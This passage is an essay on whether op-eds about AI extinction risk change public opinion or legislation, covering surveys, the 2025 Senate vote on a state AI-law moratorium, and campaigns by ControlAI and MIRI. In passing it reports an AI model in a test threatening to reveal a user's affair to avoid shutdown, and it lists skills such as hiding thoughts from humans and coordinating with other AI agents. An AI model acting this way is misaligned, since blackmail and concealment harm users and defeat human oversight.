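The margin of error is about 40 percent wider for a difference between two items than for a single item, because both figures are imprecise. The Economist item had the highest awareness, at 52 percent, four points above Yudkowsky's, but the margin of error on that difference is about 20 points either way. The Observatory would have needed roughly 2,450 people per item to have a good chance of detecting a real four-point difference. Even the 18-point gap between Yudkowsky's piece and the Fox News items, which scored around 30 percent, is just within the margin of error. The larger gap between The Economist and Fox is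 outside it, but seven items make 21 possible pairs, and about one of those gaps would fall outside the margin by chance alone.

The same problem affects the estimates of extinction risk. The observed difference between the two TIME pieces was 7 points, but the margin of error on that difference would be about 8 points if individual readers' changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, which seems plausible.

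The study also had no control group, a weakness that a larger sample wouldn't have fixed. Participants answered questions about extinction, read an article about AI and then answered the same questions again, so they could easily have guessed which answer interested the researchers. The Observatory never contacted them again to check whether the change lasted. If they were like the participants in the 2018 experiment, perhaps half of it had disappeared within ten days.

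An earlier Existential Risk Observatory study used the same method on 500 Americans and Dutch people, and their average estimate of extinction risk rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. A reader of the summary pointed out that Prolific's participants are more liberal and better educated than the public. So both studies suggest that coverage of AI risk moves people in the expected direction, but they don't establish by how much.

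People who already know the subject probably change their views less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent after a talk and discussion at Harvard. The more familiar people were with the subject beforehand, the less their views changed. That survey had no control group either, and people who attend a talk on AI extinction are not typical. But the pattern makes sense, and it suggests that op-eds are less likely to persuade officials who already work on AI.

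### The weakest message, and rising awareness

Some campaigners doubt that extinction is the right subject for a mass audience. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, behind those about weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

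Yet awareness of existential risk from AI has risen sharply. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who mention AI rose from 7 percent in that first survey to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in 2026. The latest survey had 300 participants, again from Prolific, and the Observatory warns that some didn't take the questions seriously. But sampling error is only about five points either way, so the rise since 2022 is much too large to be chance.

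These results are compatible. Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, while the Observatory counts people who think of AI when asked about extinction. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still be more likely to write to Congress about their job. Also, one of the six themes in the message test had to come last, even if all six were persuasive.

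Neither result is much evidence about op-eds. The messages in the test were only a sentence or so long, while an op-ed has 750 words to make a strange claim believable. The awareness figures reflect everything that happened over nearly four years, including the spread of ChatGPT. The Existential Risk Observatory itself guesses that the latest jump came from faster AI progress and a summer of news about AI systems going rogue.

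Op-eds could have directly caused only a small part of the rise. If each one reached 0.2 percent of adults and made half of them aware of the risk, which is about what Yudkowsky's piece seemed to do, it would add 0.1 percentage points. The 27-point rise would then require 270 such op-eds, all with new readers. Op-eds may have had a larger indirect effect by prompting other coverage.

### From the newspaper to the legislature

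One experiment shows that publishing articles can influence what the public discusses. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to let them randomise when articles on agreed subjects would run. Several outlets published on the same subject at the same time. Over the following week, Twitter users wrote about 13,000 extra posts on the broader policy area, equal to 63 percent of a normal day's discussion.

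Because the dates were random, some other event is unlikely to explain the increase, whereas one could explain what followed Yudkowsky's piece and the open letter. But one op-ed is a smaller intervention than several outlets publishing together, and posts on Twitter are weak evidence of how a committee will vote.

Research on politicians themselves is less encouraging. Helfer (2016), in *Media Effects on Politicians*, notes that media attention is crucial to what reaches the political agenda but doesn't get an issue there automatically. In her account, its influence depends on both the message and the politician who receives it. Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, ran a field experiment with state legislators and found that most did not care to learn what the public thought. If members of Congress are similar, an op-ed that shifted public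 opinion still might not affect their votes.

Legislators who don't look at polls may infer public opinion from the news. *Media reflect policy the public and the news* cites research in which media coverage helped show politicians how much citizens cared about an issue. Legislators may also use op-eds to persuade each other. Coppock and colleagues cite a claim that lawmakers routinely circulate them during debates for this purpose.

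A campaign group should be able to test directly whether an op-ed influences legislators by sending the published piece to a random half of their offices and comparing what the two halves do next. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* used a similar design, in which a legislative staffer briefed state legislators on a randomly chosen set of bills and the researchers compared the legislators' positions on those bills with their positions on the others. In the op-ed test, some legislators who weren't sent the piece would see it anyway, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

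### Amodei's op-ed and the 99–1 vote

Without such a test, we have to look at individual cases. The most promising one for op-eds is from June 2025, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the New York Times. Republicans had put the moratorium into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Less than a month later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

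The op-ed followed most of the advice in the guides. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* summarises its argument that AI was moving too fast for a ten-year ban, which was "far too blunt an instrument" when Congress had no federal plan to replace state laws. Amodei described a test in which Anthropic's own model threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. He asked for a national standard requiring AI companies to disclose how they test their models and reduce risks.

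Many other people were fighting the moratorium, which makes the timing less impressive than it looks. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, its opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. The Senate version also made additional federal broadband money conditional on states complying, in order to satisfy the rules for budget bills. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that this gave some Republicans a reason to object that had little to do with AI.

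After the op-ed appeared, the amendment's main sponsors, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Marsha Blackburn, explained their objections to the moratorium at the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025). They and two attorneys general talked about fraud, deepfakes, children, rents and a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations. None of them mentioned Amodei or catastrophic risk.

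Blackburn's later change of position is easier to trace. On 29 June she accepted a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief advocate in the Senate. It cut the ban to five years and was meant to exempt laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. That night, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the legal think tank LawAI, that the new text apparently failed to protect those laws. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders the next day, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, while the right-wing podcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. She abandoned the deal that evening.

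Davis also texted President Trump and advised him to stay neutral, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). The article credited the defeat mainly to conservatives who distrusted large technology companies, and it did not mention the op-ed.

The 99–1 margin is also misleading. Cruz backed the amendment himself once he saw that he was losing, so the vote doesn't mean that 99 senators had been persuaded. Transformer wrote that a moratorium covering only laws on extreme AI risks would probably have passed. If so, the part of the debate closest to Amodei's argument mattered least to the outcome.

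The op-ed may still have helped by showing that a leading AI company opposed the moratorium, which could have made it easier for a hesitant senator to oppose it too. But critics could also dismiss the op-ed as self-interested, and Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* did so immediately. My best guess is that the Senate would have removed the moratorium without the op-ed, given how many stronger pressures were at work.

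Amodei also didn't get the national transparency standard he had asked for. Removing the moratorium only left state laws in place, and by November 2025 supporters were trying to put a moratorium into the annual defence bill. Senators Markey and Warren were urging their fellow Democrats to oppose it again.

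## Public op-eds or quieter insider influence

Amodei didn't need the New York Times to reach senators, because most of them would take a call from the head of a leading AI company. Researchers and campaigners usually have fewer contacts, and they disagree about how to use their time. Some would rather argue in public, while others prefer insider influence, which means changing policy through private briefings, advice, drafting and jobs in government or companies.

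### The case for going public

Advocates of publicity argue that large policy changes need public pressure. A legislator can add a testing requirement to a bill without most voters noticing, but a halt to frontier AI would cost very rich companies a fortune, and few politicians would take them on without public support. In early 2024, MIRI announced that it was putting policy and communications ahead of its technical research. That May, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy aimed at persuading major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI observed that policymakers "deal mostly in compromise", but it thought nothing short of a shutdown would work, so it decided to stay blunt.

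British history gives the claim some support. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares eight UK campaigns with the one run by ControlAI, a group that wants governments to ban superintelligence. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and the Climate Change Act became law three and a half years after the campaign began. But most people already accepted that climate change was real, whereas extinction from AI is still a strange idea to many voters.

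Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objects that a popular movement would campaign on whatever attracts supporters, such as datacenters or child safety, and would eventually drop existential risk. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and the groups that organise will shape the result. McCoy is probably right about Congress. Leicht's objection is also weaker against op-eds than against mass movements, since an op-ed's author doesn't have to hold a coalition together.

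Op-eds can still recruit people for a movement. John Sherman, a television producer in Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's TIME piece. He now runs a nonprofit that explains existential risk to the public.

The second argument for publicity is that officials act on issues that are getting attention. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted an essay on X saying that superintelligence was arriving. Within hours, lawmakers in Washington were quoting it in support of a ban, according to *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026). But attention fades, and officials can respond to it with reassurance. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reported that President Trump played down the fears after a run of warnings in September.

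Campaigners can reduce this problem by having a proposal ready. On 8 September, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK. That evening in California, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Sobel can't have planned this, but his supporters had a bill to point to when the story broke.

Private channels also favour companies. lgonza and a co-author counted the AI-related meetings that ministers in the UK's technology department disclosed between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Ministers held 8.7 meetings with industry for every one with anybody else. Google and DeepMind alone had 37, while all non-industry groups combined had 28.

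Companies have advantages in public too. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political action committees, has reported raising more than $75 million, and Amodei can get into the New York Times far more easily than an unknown academic. But opponents can see a public argument and answer it. When a company tells a minister in private that a rule is unworkable, the people who could correct that claim may never hear it.

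The last argument is that people have a right to know about a danger to their lives, whether or not telling them changes policy. Otto Barten, who founded the Existential Risk Observatory, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote in TIME that AI researchers and entrepreneurs "should at least keep the public informed". MIRI considers honesty a good default and expects that speaking candidly will bring its ideas into the Overton window.

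Sceptics doubt that the public can do much with such uncertain information. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who is very worried about AI, explains in *Science and speculation* (2026) that she has some sympathy for the view that extinction probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. But an author can report the uncertainty along with the danger, and readers are entitled to hear about both, just as patients are entitled to hear about a possible tumour before the biopsy results come back.

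A more serious objection is that fear makes a few people violent. The man police arrested over the Molotov cocktail at Altman's home had reportedly written online about existential risk. Transformer points out that decades of alarming messages about climate change have led to few attacks on oil executives, and suggests that political organising gives angry people something better to do. This suggests that most readers are unlikely to become violent, but a single attacker could still kill someone.

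### The case for insider influence

Detailed policy needs trust and access. In March 2026, Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister shut down datacenters or AI models in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it. The amendment had to define "emergency" in terms a court could apply, which is hard to do in a 750-word op-ed. Even MIRI, which is blunt, says that some of its work "requires discretion or timing".

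Leicht thinks that the AI safety community's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He admits that quiet work leaves "a huge epistemic gap" between the people who think they are insiders and everyone else, and told Transformer that he doesn't have a solution to it.

Critics reply that officials can easily ignore private advice, since nobody else knows they received it. ControlAI has briefed the UK prime minister's office, and the government still opposes Sobel's bill. Transformer goes further, saying that AI safety "has excluded the public by design", leaving industry lobbyists and populists to fill the gap. Some insiders agree. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about their field's mistakes, insularity was among the most common answers.

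The early insiders had a reason to keep quiet, since publicity might attract people who wanted to build superintelligence. Transformer concedes that this worry wasn't paranoid, because Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. That reason is much weaker now that the leading companies are openly racing to build superintelligence.

Alarm can also cost its authors their credibility if disaster doesn't come. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Suppose that a reader is undecided between a forecaster who says 10 percent and one who says 1 percent. If the decade passes safely, the chance that the first forecaster was right falls only from 50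 percent to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.99) = about 48 percent.

Real readers are unlikely to be so fair. An Irish Times column, *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), had already used the figure to joke about whether to invest in a pension.

Yudkowsky's prediction depends on somebody building a sufficiently powerful AI, so a decade without one wouldn't refute him, but it wouldn't earn him any trust either. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* complained that he has no good record of predicting AI progress, while another replied that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without forecasting the weather two months ahead. This explains how someone could predict the long term without predicting the short term, but climate scientists also have decades of successful forecasts to show. Authors who want to keep their credibility should also predict something that readers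 can check within a year or two.

Inflammatory remarks by allies are another risk. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him talking about burning down the labs. He said he regretted the wording.

Most of the famous op-eds on AI risk have appeared in outlets that conservatives tend to see as left-leaning, which might make the subject partisan. The United States already shows signs of a party divide. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported that Sanders wanted candidates to start talking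 about the issue before the midterm elections. The libertarian magazine Reason soon attacked the bill.

The choice of newspaper probably had little to do with this. In the 2018 experiment, op-eds moved Democrats and Republicans in the same direction, and voters often judge a bill by which politicians sponsor it. In Britain, where the Guardian has covered the campaign closely, more than 70 MPs and peers from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats, the SNP and elsewhere signed a letter supporting Sobel's ban. Still, an author could offer the next piece to the Wall Street Journal or the Washington Examiner with little extra effort.

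### Why company researchers write less freely

Researchers at AI companies know the most about the newest models but have the least freedom to write about them. They may need their employer's approval to publish and may have to leave out confidential evidence, and readers are likely to treat a personal opinion as the company's. A researcher who angers the company could lose their salary and any influence over its safety work.

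An academic with a secure post rarely needs permission to publish. Campaigners publish as part of their job, but they can't always say what they think. A ControlAI employee who came to think that a ban was a mistake could hardly expect to keep their job after saying so in TIME. Academics and campaigners also can't see what happens inside AI companies. Bengio and Stix (2025) describe this secrecy as a threat to society in itself in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*.

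Some company researchers speak out anyway. Coxon did so on the day he resigned, and said he was leaving the industry. Hubinger, who was still working at Anthropic, replied that he agreed and that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anthropic evidently tolerates a good deal of candour from a senior researcher, but a junior researcher elsewhere might not get the same treatment.

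### Ian Hogarth's essay and his appointment

In April 2023, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, warned in the Financial Times that "God-like AI" might make humanity obsolete or destroy it. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) summarised his requests, which included more research on alignment, cooperation between companies and openness to government oversight. On 18 June, the UK government named him chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million to spend on AI safety.

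The government had reasons besides the essay to give him the job. He had been writing about AI since 2018, and the founder of an AI start-up told UKTN (2023) that his record of building companies and spotting talent was "exactly the skillset needed". Nobody can tell from the dates whether ministers would have picked him without the essay.

Hogarth's public warning about human extinction did not disqualify him. That counts against the idea that alarm always ruins a person's standing with officials, although his requests were moderate and he was already well connected. We can learn little from his case about how often alarm does harm, because people who lose a government job over an op-ed rarely hear the reason.

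The essay also seems to have helped him after his appointment. When he appealed for AI specialists to join the taskforce, *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest* shared the appeal on a forum that many safety researchers use. It said that he had written the Financial Times piece and seemed to take existential risk seriously, which potential recruits couldn't have learned from a private briefing.

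### ControlAI's combined campaign

ControlAI combines publicity with private briefings. Its *Superintelligent AI* describes three activities: informing the public, helping people contact their representatives, and briefing policymakers. For December 2024 to January 2026, ControlAI (2026) reported 18 media publications and 14 videos resulting from its work, and more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. It has now briefed over 400 lawmakers in four countries.

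ControlAI's best-documented results are in Britain, where about three staff members started with no parliamentary contacts. By May 2026, 125 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies had signed a statement that called superintelligence a threat to national security and asked for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. That is about 94 signatures a year, versus 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign that lgonza considers the closest comparison. lgonza and the co-author disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and most of their figures come from ControlAI.

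The briefings appear to have done more than the mass emails. About half of the politicians who hadn't already signed did so after a meeting, while more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers produced an estimated five to ten signatures. But at the meetings' success rate, 160 meetings would yield only about 78 signatures, so dozens of politicians probably signed by some other route. Publicity may also have made politicians more willing to accept a meeting, an effect these figures don't measure.

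Signatures are easier to win than laws. The campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords and the amendment on emergency shutdowns. ControlAI then published the letter from more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers. The government answered that Sobel's bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In November, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was preparing to lead the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). ControlAI has made it respectable for British politicians to discuss extinction, but it hasn't yet persuaded the government.

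MIRI also combines the two approaches. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its president, met Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, seven months before Sanders proposed his ban. Their bluntness in public evidently hadn't prevented them from getting access to him, though he was already a critic of powerful technology companies, so he was an easier audience than most.

### Two TIME op-eds in autumn 2026

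Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) in TIME on 23 September. Ten days later the magazine published Geoffrey Irving's *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Irving had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, a post he has since left.

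| | Miotti | Irving |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Head of a campaign group | Former government chief scientist |
| Claim | Governments should not wait for another warning shot | About a 50 percent chance that everyone dies; the experts' disputes won't end in time |
| Policy ask | Prohibit superintelligence | Pause AI development now |

Irving linked to Miotti's piece when he wrote that recent warnings understated the danger. He believes that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. *Media Monitor* (2026) lists the four skills he thinks an AI would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from humans, and planning with other AI agents. He argues that companies already train for very similar skills.

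Irving says his 50 percent is not a precise estimate. He uses it to argue that the most basic disputes about AI safety are unresolved and will probably stay that way until it is too late to act. This is a good answer to people who want firmer probabilities before making policy, because waiting is also a decision. But his argument doesn't show that a pause is right, since someone equally uncertain could favour mandatory testing.

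A ban on superintelligence leaves today's AI alone only if lawmakers can define superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that systems already in use have the traits the Sanders bill would prohibit. A pause avoids some of that difficulty by stopping development more broadly, but somebody has to decide when it ends.

Irving is probably more persuasive to officials because he spent years inside the companies and then advised a government. Readers expect Miotti, as the head of a campaign against superintelligence, to call for a ban. But Miotti is better placed to follow up after publication, because ControlAI can send staff to explain the proposal to interested legislators. His piece came out on the same day as the Sanders bill, so it can't have inspired the bill, but it may have helped explain the idea to TIME's readers.

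### What op-eds add when insiders speak out

Coxon's resignation thread had 169 million views within five days (paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). That is more than 400 times the most favourable estimate of an op-ed's readership, although a view may only mean that somebody scrolled past. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, pointed out in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026) that Coxon's warning was hardly new. She thought it spread because safety researchers still inside the labs, such as Hubinger, agreed with it.

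Company leaders don't need a newspaper to get attention either. After Amodei published an essay on his own website that month, China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering". An outsider's op-ed can't attract as much attention.

But attention to a danger doesn't settle what to do about it, and if only insiders are writing, the public mostly hears about remedies that the companies can accept. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and then set out a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. He promised to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, and Altman quickly made a similar promise. Miotti's op-ed appeared 15 days after Coxon's thread and Irving's 25 days after it, while editors still had a news hook, and both asked for much more than Amodei had offered.

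An op-ed can also make an argument too long for seven posts on X, and it reaches some officials who would ignore a viral thread. The researcher writing about audits could open with Amodei's promise and ask exactly what the evaluators will see.
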